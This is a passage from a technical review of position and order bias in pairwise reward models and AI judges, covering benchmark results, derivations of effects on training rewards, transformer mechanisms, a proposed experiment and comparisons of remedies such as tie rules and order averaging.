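Researchers can audit pairwise reward models by swapping the order of the two responses, as they do with AI judges. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on six benchmarks. They ran each benchmark in its original order, with every pair reversed, and with a random mix of the two. Three of these models, RRM-7B and the two RM-R1 models, reason in writing before choosing. The other two, Rubric-RM and the paper's own Rubric-ARM, first write a rubric for the prompt and then judge both responses against it.

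The table shows accuracy on PPE-IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. The last column shows the gap between each model's best and worst result across the three runs, averaged over all six benchmarks.

| Reward model | Original order | Reversed | Random mix | Average gap, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B (from Qwen) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 4.6 points |
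| RM-R1-7B (from DeepSeek) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 6.2 points |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 1.3 points |

Reversing the pairs changed RRM-7B's accuracy by 46.2 points, so at least 46% of its verdicts must have flipped. Its position effect could be larger still, because the change in accuracy also depends on how the benchmark arranges its answers. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the correct response originally comes first, and let $a_F$ and $a_S$ be the model's accuracy when the correct response is first and second. Then

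$$\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{reversed}} = (2q - 1)(a_F - a_S)$$

The factor $2q - 1$ is zero on a balanced benchmark, so a small gap is little evidence of a weak position effect unless most of the correct responses are in the same position. On PPE-IFEval, RRM-7B's gap of 46 points is possible only if at least 73% of the correct responses are in the same position. The small gaps of the other four models are therefore good evidence that they have much weaker position effects than RRM-7B.

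The two RM-R1 models were stable but barely more accurate than chance, scoring between 50% and 55% on PPE-IFEval in every run.

The RM-R1 models had larger gaps on InfoBench, another instruction-following benchmark. Reversing the pairs lowered the Qwen version's accuracy from 81.8% to 69.9% and the DeepSeek version's from 78.3% to 68.4%. These differences are less certain than RRM-7B's. A random mix of the two orders should score about halfway between them, but the Qwen version scored 71.3% instead of the expected 75.9%, so chance can apparently move these results by several points. RRM-7B's score on the random mix for PPE-IFEval was within 2 points of the midpoint.

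### Images and videos

Order effects can be equally large in evaluators of generated images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested three vision-language models on pairs of images from the human-preference dataset HPDv3. Reversing the order of the images reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 49.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 88.7% to 56.1% for GPT-5 and from 91.7% to 61.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompted judges, not trained reward models, but the paper also uses similar judges to supply rewards for training image generators. A developer who tested Gemini only in the original order would overestimate its accuracy by 15 points compared with the average of both orders.

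That average, 76.6%, was no better than the 76.9% of HPSv3, a scalar reward model that scores one image at a time and so can't favour a position. HPSv3 had an advantage because it comes from the same paper as the HPDv3 dataset. Its lack of position bias did not ensure that it judged unfamiliar material well. On the text-to-image part of another benchmark, MM-RewardBench2, its accuracy was only 60.2%, compared with 75.1% for Gemini.

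Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AesRM*, measured how often reward models that compare the aesthetics of two videos reverse their verdict when the videos are swapped. On the paper's own benchmark of about 2,500 expert-labelled pairs, UniRM, a general-purpose reward model, reversed 29.9% of its verdicts. The figures for the paper's own models were 16.4% for AesRM-Base, which gives only a verdict, and 21.1% for AesRM-CoT, which also writes out its reasoning. Their advantage did not carry over to a second benchmark, GenAI-Bench, where all three models had flip rates between 10.4% and 10.8%. Without repeats in the same order, we can't tell how many of the flips were noise.

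Han and colleagues report that one stage of AesRM's training reduced position bias by 6%. In that stage, before the model saw any pairs, it learned to name attributes of single images, such as exposure and shot composition. Single images have no order, so this can't have taught the model to ignore position. More likely, the model became better at seeing differences between videos, which left fewer close pairs. A fixed order term would produce this drop in bias, because it changes the model's choice only when a pair is close.

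### What biased labels do to a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model can't favour a response because of its position, but it can still learn from labellers who do. The effect on the model depends on how the labelling pipeline arranged the responses.

If the pipeline randomized the order of the responses, position is unrelated to the text, and the bias weakens the preferences in the data. For nearly equal responses, it multiplies the score differences the reward model learns by roughly $1 - \tanh^2(g/2)$, where $g$ is the labeller's order term. Liu and colleagues derived this factor for averaged verdicts. The reduction is under half a percent for human labellers with an order term of magnitude 0.13, and about 17% for an AI labeller like Gemini 3.1 Pro in *LLMAdBench*, with a magnitude of 0.87.

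A fixed order does more damage because the labels give whichever system holds the favoured position a bonus of $g$ in log-odds, and the reward model learns to reward that system's style. Swapping two responses would not reveal this bias, because it is now part of each response's score.

The form of the labels also matters. Some developers train scalar models on ratings (regression), and others on choices between two responses (Bradley–Terry). If an annotator who has just read several excellent responses rates each response in the next pair one point too low, regression would teach the model scores that are too low. In a comparison, the error would cancel because it affects both responses equally.

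Wang and colleagues trained regression and Bradley–Terry reward models on the same prompts and responses and found little difference between them. On the benchmark RewardBench, the best regression model scored 93.0% and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7%. But RewardBench only compares responses to the same prompt, so it would miss an error that shifts all the scores for one prompt relative to those for another.

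The order of earlier turns in a conversation might also affect a reward model's scalar score, but a test has to separate this from the model's sensitivity to any rewording. Researchers could keep the final response fixed, swap two earlier turns that don't depend on each other, and compare the change in score with the change from paraphrasing those turns in place. Only a larger change from the swap would suggest that order matters.

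### Whether models inherit the bias or acquire it

A pairwise reward model could get its order effect from the labels, the training procedure or the language model it was trained from. Human annotators' lean toward one position looks too small to explain the worst cases by simple imitation. A model that reproduced the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference would have an order term of about −0.13, while RRM-7B's results on PPE-IFEval imply an order term of at least about 1.0 in magnitude. This compares only magnitudes, since nothing connects RRM-7B's bias to those labels.

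Training could amplify a small lean, though. Leaving out undecided tasks, the second response won 53.3% of the time in HelpSteer2-Preference. Suppose a model can't tell which of two responses is better and picks the second with probability $\pi$. If training gives it a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is

$$0.533\,\pi + 0.467\,(1 - \pi)$$

This is highest at $\pi = 1$, so the model gets the most reward by always picking the second response when it is unsure. A training objective that fits the probability of each label would lead to $\pi = 0.533$. So the same labels could produce a strong order effect under the first objective and a negligible one under the second.

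Xu and colleagues use a reward for matching the label, but they shuffle the responses during training, which removes any benefit from favouring a position. They credit the shuffling for Rubric-ARM's stability, but they didn't train a version without it. Rubric-RM, which had only supervised training, was already almost as stable, so the written rubrics may account for much of the improvement.

There is also evidence that the bias can exist before any reward-model training. The researchers had only prompted the three image judges, yet all three had gaps of over 30 points. They were all more accurate in the same order, so they favoured the same position despite coming from different developers.

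To separate these sources, researchers could measure a language model's order term, then train copies of the model on the same labelled pairs with the responses in each pair in their original order, reversed or shuffled. If the order term changed sign when the training order was reversed, the model would have learned it from the data. If every copy kept the starting model's order term, this training would not be the source. Researchers would also need human labels collected in both orders to tell whether the annotators were biased or the pipeline put better responses in one position.

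### What an order term does to training

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot by having a pairwise reward model compare each new response with a fixed reference response. The chatbot gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If its response always comes first, it wins with probability $\sigma(d + g)$, where $d$ is the reward model's preference for the response over the reference and $g$ is the order term.

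Without an order term, increasing $d$ from 0 to 0.5 raises the chatbot's probability of winning from 0.50 to 0.62. With an order term of 2, the same improvement raises it only from 0.88 to 0.92. The chatbot was already winning most comparisons because of its position, so the improvement adds little to the reward.

The table shows how much a 0.5 improvement in quality raises the probability of winning, from three starting points. The order term is 2 in every results column except the first.

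| Starting $d$ | No order term | Chatbot always first | Chatbot always second | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.122 | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.018 | 0.109 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.122 | 0.065 |

When the chatbot always comes first, the reward for improving almost disappears as the chatbot gets better. Randomizing the order restores little of the lost signal at the start (0.053, compared with 0.122 for an unbiased reward model), but it keeps the signal from fading over this range, because the comparisons in which the chatbot comes second become more informative as it improves.

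Randomizing also adds noise. Many training methods compare several responses to the same prompt and reinforce those with above-average rewards. If the order is random for each response, two responses equal in quality to the reference could have win probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 only because of their positions. That difference of 0.76 is far larger than any of the improvements in the table. It averages out over many comparisons, but training needs more of them to detect a real improvement. If every response to a prompt is placed before the reference, they all share the same advantage, which cancels when the method subtracts their average reward.

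Xu and colleagues avoid most of this noise by querying Rubric-ARM in both orders for each response and averaging the two results, so the reward is 0, ½ or 1. The expected gain from an improvement is the same as with a random order, but two equally good responses no longer receive different expected rewards because of their positions. This requires twice as many calls to the reward model.

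## Whether AI evaluators behave like a running tally or like retrieval

An AI judge that gives a ten-turn conversation a 6 could have revised a running score at every turn, or it could have worked out the score at the end from the text in its context. Theories of human judgement predict different behaviour in the two cases, and researchers can test those predictions on a language model without assuming that it works like a person. No study appears to have applied this distinction by name to AI judges, so the evidence comes from the models' architecture and from experiments with other aims.

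### What the architecture allows

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words) in a stack of layers. Each token has a state, a list of numbers that every layer updates with information from other tokens. In simplified form, the state of the token at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v\big(h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

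where the attention weights $a_{ti}$ add up to 1 and $v$ is a learned transformation. The condition $i \le t$ is the causal mask. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

The judge generates its verdict after everything else, so the sum covers the whole input. The states from the first turn are still available, unchanged by later turns. This resembles retrieval, but the judge has much better access to the material than a person does a week after reading a brochure.

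But each of those states reflects only what came before it. Suppose a judge compares two answers, one dating an event to 1912 and the other to 1915. The model processes the first answer without any information about the second, so only the second answer's states can reflect the conflict between the dates. Swapping the answers changes which one's states can reflect it. Even a judge that attended equally to both answers would therefore use different information in the two orders.

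A transformer can also behave like a running tally, or combine a tally with retrieval. The state of the last token in turn 5 can depend on all five turns, so it could hold a summary of how the conversation is going. The verdict might then draw mainly on such summaries instead of on the turns themselves. A recurrent network, an older design, is closer to a pure tally because it keeps a single state and updates it with each token.

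### How masks and position encodings favour some positions

A small example shows how the causal mask can favour early text. Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the third token's state is an equal mix of all three tokens. In the next layer, it averages the three tokens' states, all of which include the first token, so the mix becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. The first token's share keeps growing with more layers.

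The formula above also carries each token's own previous state forward, which the example left out. If half of each new state comes from the old one, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token has the least influence.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) gives a general analysis of the first of these effects and adds position encodings, which tell the model how far apart tokens are. Common encodings weaken attention over distance, which favours recent text. The paper finds a trade-off between this decay and the growing importance of early tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines the mask, the carried-forward states and the encodings, and predicts broad, often U-shaped patterns of influence. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence of input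 tokens than those from calculations that ignored the carried-forward states or gave them a fixed share.

Training also affects which part of a list a model favours. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list in any order did so almost perfectly, but tended to start from the beginning. Models that had to recall only the last few items favoured the end. GPT-2 models that learned both tasks recalled the middle of the list worst.

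To test the role of the mask, Salvatore and colleagues gave the whole-list task to two other designs. A recurrent network showed strong primacy, with near-perfect recall near the start of the list. T5, a transformer whose encoder lets every token attend to the whole list, showed none. The researchers conclude that primacy may largely stem from processing text in one direction. However, the two networks differ in much more than masking, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of masking. Primacy also isn't evidence of retrieval, because the recurrent network showed it and most resembles a running tally.

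They also disrupted the layers in which the first token attracted most of the attention, a pattern called an attention sink. This removed the primacy effect and lowered recall across the whole list, but had no significant effect on recalling the last few items. Because the intervention disrupted entire layers, it may have removed more than the sinks.

None of this predicts which answer a particular judge will favour. The judges in *LLMAdBench* did not all lean the same way. If they all use causal masks, as most chatbots do, the mask can't have determined which way each one leaned.

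### Scores and notes as a written tally

A judge that writes notes as it reads, such as a score for each turn or a comment about the user, can attend to those notes later. If the conversation stays in the context, the judge can use both the notes and the original text. If the software replaces old turns with a summary to save space, the judge has to use that summary as a running tally of those turns.

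A model's earlier outputs can make its later ones less faithful to the original evidence. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave language models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its values elsewhere. The models either gave each value in response to a separate request or wrote all the values in a single reply, where each new value depended on those before it. Values written in a single reply were more consistent with one another but less faithful to the given points. A judge that writes scores for ten turns in one conversation could drift from the evidence in the same way.

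A judge can also be influenced by a record from an earlier evaluation or chat. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' labelling test, a wrong label from an earlier evaluation made GPT-4.1 more likely to make the same mistake, so a score that software carries from one round to the next can act as a tally that the current judge did not start. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested notes that five Claude models wrote for themselves. In an earlier chat, a user either described a painful event and asked for kindness, or complained that reassuring feedback had let errors through. The paper reports that the resulting notes can make later judgements too flattering or too critical, even though they recorded what a user wanted and contained nothing about the quality of the work the models went on to judge.

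A single score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. New evidence should change a score of 60 more easily after two turns than after twenty. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) studies this difference with coin tosses, adding 8, 16 or 32 new outcomes in several orders before asking the model to predict the next one.

### Tests that move the evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) contains the most controlled test of evidence order. Language models read results from related experiments and estimated the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for example that a drug raises the activity of a gene in a certain cancer cell line. To test the effect of position, the researchers put one compelling result in favour of the hypothesis at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten. The other nine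 results were neutral and always in the same order.

The researchers measured the first-position advantage in decibans (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. An advantage of 1 dB multiplies the odds by 1.26 and moves a probability from 50% to about 56%. In a second test, they showed each model a supporting result, an equal and opposite refuting one, and then both. If a model adds up evidence, the pair should move the log-odds by the sum of the two separate shifts. The last column shows how far each model departed from that sum. The three Ibis0 models are versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained on this task.

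| Model | First-position advantage | 95% interval | Departure from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, returns only a number | +1.01 dB | +0.82 to +1.22 | 4.16 dB |
| Qwen3, no written reasoning | +0.69 dB | +0.21 to +1.18 | 7.54 dB |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 dB | +0.11 to +0.30 | 2.87 dB |
| Ibis0, no written reasoning | +0.18 dB | +0.10 to +0.26 | 0.94 dB |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 dB | −0.29 to +0.23 | 0.26 dB |
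| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 dB | −0.37 to −0.18 | 1.55 dB |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 dB | −0.34 to −0.21 | 0.98 dB |

The position effects are small, and their direction depends on the model. The largest appears in the version of Ibis0 designed like a scalar reward model, so the order of material within a single input can change such a model's output. But Ibis0 forecasts experiments, and a reward model that scores chatbot answers might behave differently.

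Written reasoning lowered the first-position advantage by 0.49 dB in Qwen3 and 0.45 dB in Ibis0, plausibly because the model writes its reasoning after seeing all ten results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also reasoned at length before answering, which may be why their order effects were small. In the Ibis0 version without reasoning, the last position was as influential as the first, so comparing only those two positions would have shown no order effect.

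Other tests have found much larger effects. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports that text order shifted the judgements of two 27-billion-parameter models by 41.8 and 26.7 percentage points. The study tested whether better-organized evidence helps, and even its sham control reduced these shifts to 16.0 and 11.7 points. The size of an order effect therefore depends on the rest of the prompt as well as on the model.

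Lei and Cooper tested whether order affects the final estimate when the evidence is the same. They revealed the points on an unknown curve one at a time, with the most informative first, the least informative first, or in random order, and asked for predictions after each. They ran the same sequences through a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves. Without measurement noise and with an average of zero assumed in advance, its prediction at $x$ is

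$$\hat{y}(x) = k(x)^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

where $y$ holds the observed values, $K$ holds the assumed similarity between each pair of observed points, and $k(x)$ holds their similarity to $x$. Reordering the observations rearranges all three in the same way, and the changes cancel.

The Gaussian process therefore reached the same final state in every order, while the language models' final estimates could depend on the order. The models' confidence also fell before it recovered. This happened earlier when the most informative points came first and later when they came last. Lei and Cooper did not ask the models to reason in writing. Doing so might have reduced the effect, as it did for Igoe and colleagues.

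### The results against the predictions

Hogarth and Einhorn's step-by-step rule predicts no order effect in Igoe and colleagues' position test. Neutral results leave the belief unchanged, so the compelling result adds the same amount wherever it appears. A running average with fixed weights predicts a recency effect, because each neutral result after the compelling one pulls the belief back towards the middle. The four models that favoured the first position fit neither rule. Their preference could come from a tally that becomes less sensitive with each result, or from retrieval that gives extra weight to early text. A tally or retrieval could also explain Claude Opus 5's slight preference for later positions.

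The opposing pairs are more informative about a plain tally, which only adds up the evidence. Qwen3 without reasoning missed the sum by 7.54 dB, a factor of almost six in the odds, so it was not simply adding evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the sum, as a plain tally would, but so would a model that looks back at both results and weighs them correctly.

Lei and Cooper's result rules out any evaluator, whether it tallies or retrieves, that gives all the evidence equal weight regardless of order. It also shows how easily researchers could mistake retrieval for a tally. The paper's notation implies that each request contained the observations so far and none of the model's earlier estimates. If so, the model carried nothing forward between requests and made each estimate by reading a slightly longer list from the start, even though the sequence of estimates looks like someone revising a belief.

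AMEL adds evidence on the effect of series length. Temkit's histories contained verdicts on other items, so the theories apply only if the evaluator keeps a tally of the standard those items set, rather than of one item's merits. If that tally were a simple sum, it would keep growing as the history got longer. A history with 90% "no" verdicts contains about 4 more "no"s than "yes"es after five turns and 40 more after fifty, but the next verdict shifted by about the same amount in both cases.

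A tally that gives each new turn a fixed weight levels off. To reach 90% of its final value within five turns, it needs a weight of at least 0.37 per turn, and five turns at the start of a 50-turn history would then have practically no influence left. Retrieval that favours recent turns also predicts that the effect levels off and that early turns lose their influence. In AMEL, the position of the skewed turns made no difference, which at face value counts against both explanations and leaves something like an equal average of all the turns.

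But the position test was uninformative, since balanced turns alone had the same effect. Early saturation is also less general than the main result suggests. Between 5 and 50 turns, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" rose by a further 4 points when the verdicts in those turns were mostly "no", and by 13 points when they were mostly "yes". Temkit has no data below five turns, so the shift could have levelled off after the first turn.

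An equally weighted average of earlier verdicts also doesn't explain why a balanced history had almost as much effect as a mostly-"no" one. Neither a tally nor retrieval predicts a shift that comes mostly from having earlier verdicts in the context, whatever they are.

Two results count against the version of the running tally in which the evaluator keeps a separate score for each option, because those scores should not depend on the alternatives. Adding an irrelevant option changed Jev's odds between two others, and an assertive tone counted for more when options were compared than when each was scored separately.

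*Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* is the closest evidence on response mode, but it does not show whether an AI judge's interim scores affect its final one.

### An experiment that could decide

The experiment would use 400 transcripts, each with ten unrelated requests and ten replies. For every reply, researchers would write a good version and a version with one factual error, then choose between them at random. They would shuffle the order of the requests so no subject always came first. Because the requests are unrelated, a later reply could not correct an earlier one.

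In the end-only condition, the judge reads the whole transcript and scores it from 0 to 100. In the turn-by-turn condition, it scores the conversation so far after each reply, and its earlier scores stay in the context. A regression then recovers how much each turn contributes to the final score $S$:

$$S = b + \sum_{t=1}^{10} w_t\, x_t + \text{error}$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if reply $t$ is good and 0 if it contains the error. Smith and colleagues ran a similar regression on crowdworkers' ratings, but their predictors were the workers' own marks. Here the researchers control the quality of each reply, so $w_t$ measures its effect. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) also has a judge score every turn, but it fixes the weights in advance, and in its main ten-turn setting they all equal 0.10.

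Suppose ten good replies earn 50 points more than ten bad ones, and the unexplained variation has a standard deviation of 10 points. With a sample of 400, each weight has a standard error of about $2 \times 10/\sqrt{400} = 1$ point, which is enough to detect a difference of 4 points between the first and last weights with 80% power. If the evaluator averages the turns equally, each turn is worth 5 points. With a running tally that gives each new turn a 30% weight, the last turn is worth 15 points and the first only 0.6.

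If the judge keeps a running tally even when it isn't asked for interim scores, the weights should be similar in both conditions. If they differ, asking for interim scores has changed how the judge reaches its verdict. But retrieval could produce any pattern of weights, so the experiment also needs to alter the record.

In the turn-by-turn condition, researchers can edit the context just before the tenth reply. One edit adds 10 points to the score the judge recorded after turn nine, without changing the conversation. The other replaces one earlier flawed reply with its good version and keeps all the recorded scores the same. The table shows how much each edit would change the final score for three imaginary judges.

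| Judge | Recorded score raised by 10 points | One earlier reply corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the new reply with the recorded score | +9 points | 0 |
| Weighs all ten replies again and ignores the recorded score | 0 | +5 points |
| Gives equal weight to both methods | +4.5 points | +2.5 points |

If repeated scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, comparing 400 edited transcripts with their originals would measure the average change in score to within about 0.7 points. Small edits are best, because the judge could disregard a recorded score that plainly contradicts the conversation.

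These edits can't reveal a tally that exists only in the model's internal states, but moving the instructions can. If the criterion comes after the transcript, the causal mask prevents it from affecting how the model processes the transcript, so the judge can't have kept a tally on that criterion while reading. The equivalent for a human participant is a surprise request for a judgement. Researchers would need a criterion that the model is unlikely to assess by default, such as whether each reply names a source, and would vary which replies meet it. If accuracy and turn weights stay the same wherever the criterion appears, the judge doesn't need a tally formed during reading.

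The design could include a counterpart to the recall tests that psychologists used. *RankJudge* asks its judges to identify the round with the worst reply before they give a verdict. Here it would be better to ask after the verdict, because asking first could prompt the judge to look back.

Researchers should also check that the regression can recover a known rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) instructs models to follow specified rules for updating beliefs and gives them the same court evidence in opposite orders. A judge told to give each new reply a 30% weight should produce weights close to 15 points for the last turn, 10.5 for the ninth and 7.4 for the eighth. If it doesn't, either the judge can't follow the rule or the method can't detect it, and the other results would be hard to interpret.

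The two scoring conditions, the two edits and the moved criterion would take about 5,600 calls per judge before repeats. Temkit made 8,190 calls per model for most of the models in AMEL.

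## Trials of remedies

Developers can address an order effect by changing how they query the judge, how they train it, or how the model reads its input. Several of these remedies bring the flip rate to zero or close to it. Fewer have measurably improved the accuracy of verdicts, and one common measure makes a gain in consistency look like a gain in accuracy.

### Consistent verdicts and correct ones

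Suppose every pair has a correct answer, and a judge that never calls a tie sees each pair in both orders. Let $R$ be the share of pairs it gets right in both orders, $W$ the share it gets wrong in both, and $F$ the share on which it flips. Each flipped pair counts as half right, so the judge's average accuracy is

$$R + \frac{F}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{R - W}{2}$$

Turning flips into consistent verdicts therefore raises accuracy only if more of them end up right in both orders than wrong in both.

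Many papers report $R$ alone and call it position-consistent accuracy. A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict scores 25% on this measure. A judge that tosses one coin per pair and picks the same response in both orders scores 50%, although it is no more accurate.

### Ties and averages

Randomizing the order takes one call per pair and cancels the bias in the long run, but not in any single verdict.

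The pipeline can query the judge twice per pair, once in each order. Under the tie rule, it keeps the verdict if both calls agree and records a tie if they don't. Alternatively, it can average the judge's log-odds for the two orders, which cancels the order term. This works even if position matters more on some pairs than on others, because the correction is computed separately for each pair.

The two rules can rank the same systems differently. The table shows ten imaginary comparisons between systems X and Y by a judge with an order term of 1, which favours the first response. Each percentage is the probability that the judge picks X, and its verdict in each order is the system it is more likely to pick.

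| Pair | X first | X second | Tie rule | Averaged log-odds | Winner after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 65% | X | 83% | X |
| 2 | 92% | 60% | X | 80% | X |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | X | 77% | X |
| 4 | 80% | 35% | Tie | 60% | X |
| 5 | 69% | 23% | Tie | 45% | Y |
| 6 | 65% | 20% | Tie | 40% | Y |
| 7 | 60% | 17% | Tie | 35% | Y |
| 8 | 55% | 14% | Tie | 31% | Y |
| 9 | 31% | 6% | Y | 14% | Y |
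| 10 | 23% | 4% | Y | 10% | Y |

X would win eight of the ten pairs if it were always shown first, and three if it were always shown second. Under the tie rule, X has three wins, Y has two and five pairs are tied, so X ranks ahead. After averaging, Y wins six pairs to four and ranks ahead. The ranking changes because of pairs 5 to 8, where the judge favoured Y more strongly when Y came first than it favoured X when X came first. The tie rule ignores that difference in strength and counts all four pairs as ties.

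Averaging needs probabilities or graded scores, because with plain verdicts a win in one order and a loss in the other average to half a win, the same as a tie. Both rules also need every pair in both orders. When most pairs appear in only one order, a pipeline can instead fit an order term for each judge, as Cai and colleagues do in DIAL.

Soumik (2026) compared nine remedies on five judges. The paper shares its main title, *Judging the Judges*, with Shi and colleagues' study. The table shows how often verdicts matched the labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 of LLMBar's adversarial pairs. "Reasoning" means a single call in which the judge had to analyse the responses step by step before choosing.

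| Judge | MT-Bench, baseline | Tie rule | Reasoning | LLMBar, baseline | Tie rule | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |

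The tie rule helped every judge slightly on MT-Bench, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing many combinations. The rule hurt every judge on LLMBar.

Much of this contrast comes from the scoring. Soumik counts a tie as correct only if the label is also a tie. MT-Bench's human labels include ties, but on LLMBar one response is always better, so every tie is an error and the tie rule scores $R$ instead of $R + F/2$. If GPT-4o would have been equally accurate in the other order and seldom called ties itself, its drop of 11.1 points suggests that it flipped on about 22% of the pairs. Counting these ties as half a win would have removed the drop on average. The LLMBar result is a good reason to avoid the tie rule when a pipeline has to pick a winner, but it doesn't show that querying both orders makes a judge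 worse at recognizing quality.

Soumik also concludes that position bias is now negligible in these judges, because they favored one position by at most 0.04 when the two responses were identical. But the judges could call a tie, which is an easy choice for identical texts, so the test is weak evidence about how they treat different answers of similar quality. Under the tie rule, 32.8% of Claude's MT-Bench verdicts were ties, and some presumably came from reversals.

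*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports tests of averaging on typed decision models, using 439 items. Averaging the probabilities over both orders removed the position bias by construction, but changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was clearly above zero. When a model's verdict changes with the order, averaging selects the verdict to which the model gave the higher probability, so it improves on a single order only if that verdict is more often the right one.

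The same paper advises developers to query typed decision models in both orders, and states that no 2026 LLM judge has a position bias. The latter claim is too general, because *LLMAdBench* found strong position biases in several recent judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, when the two texts were nearly identical.

### Permuted rubrics

When a judge scores one response against a list of score descriptions, the equivalent remedy is to shuffle the list, ask the judge again and average the scores. Xu and colleagues compared their ten balanced orders of the list with ten random orders and with the usual order repeated ten times.

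Balanced orders raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.083 over the usual order, most clearly for judges with a strong position preference. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, so a developer doesn't need a special design. Repeating the usual order ten times gave 8% of the benefit of ten balanced orders, while five balanced orders gave 87%. Three orders gave most of the improvement, so the remedy can take as few as three calls per item instead of one.

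When one prompt asks for several scores, shuffling the scores leaves the order of the criteria unchanged. Xu and colleagues tested that remedy separately, with 8 or 12 calls per item. It reliably improved agreement with people in six of 12 combinations, by 0.02 to 0.09.

### Telling the judge to ignore order, or to reason first

Common advice is to tell the judge that order should not influence its evaluation and to require a detailed rationale before the verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends both. Neither requires an extra model call, though a rationale makes the output longer.

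When Xu and colleagues tried the instruction on rubrics, the judges' preference for particular positions was still 99% as strong. Asking for a step-by-step check reduced it to 92%, and two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it to 66%. Writing the same rubric as prose instead of a list increased it to 121%. An instruction might work better when the judge compares two responses, although readers' endorsements still swayed the models that Agrawal and Mamidi told to judge only the text.

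The results for written reasoning are mixed. In Soumik's trial, it raised Claude's accuracy by 7 points on MT-Bench and 13 on LLMBar, and required one longer reply. The other judges gained 4 points at most. These figures measure accuracy in one order, so they don't show whether written reasoning made the judges less sensitive to order.

A combined remedy prompts the model for both reasoning and scores on five criteria, queries it in both orders and applies the tie rule. With this prompt, Claude's share of ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, probably because its two verdicts agreed more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement with people on MT-Bench, the highest figure in the trial, for about a tenth of a cent per comparison. But the combination lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%.

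More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce bias. Xu and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B on one set of stories. Their test statistic for position preference fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort. Among Han and colleagues' video reward models, the version that wrote out its reasoning flipped its judgments more often than the one that didn't.

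### Fresh contexts and shuffled batches

A fresh context for each item removes the influence of earlier items. It takes one call per item and repeats the instructions each time, which looks expensive but often isn't. Suppose the instructions take 500 tokens and each of 50 items takes 300. Leaving out the judge's replies, fresh contexts require the model to read 40,000 tokens, and a single prompt with all 50 items requires 15,500. A continuing conversation, where every new turn includes all the earlier ones, requires

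$$50 \times 500 + 300 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 407{,}500$$

Discounts for recently processed text narrow these gaps. If such text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, the conversation costs the same as 54,700 new tokens. Fresh contexts that share the stored instructions cost the same as 17,950 new tokens, only slightly more than the single prompt.

An evaluator can still apply a poor standard when it judges each item in a fresh context. In AMEL, GPT-4.1 Nano's verdicts on code in fresh contexts were stricter than the labels. A developer can set the standard by putting the same worked examples in every fresh context. The examples may also shift the verdicts, but they are the same for every item.

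When a pipeline has to judge items in batches, shuffling them prevents one system's outputs from always following another's, so contrast effects don't consistently favour either system. Shuffling may not restore the verdicts that the judge would give in a fresh context, since alternating good and bad items didn't do so in AMEL. Judging each item in several differently shuffled batches and averaging the results would reduce the variation caused by neighbouring items, but each extra batch requires one more judgement per item. No controlled trial seems to have tested whether shuffled batches or fresh contexts make AI judges more accurate.

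### Scoring the options first, then comparing a few

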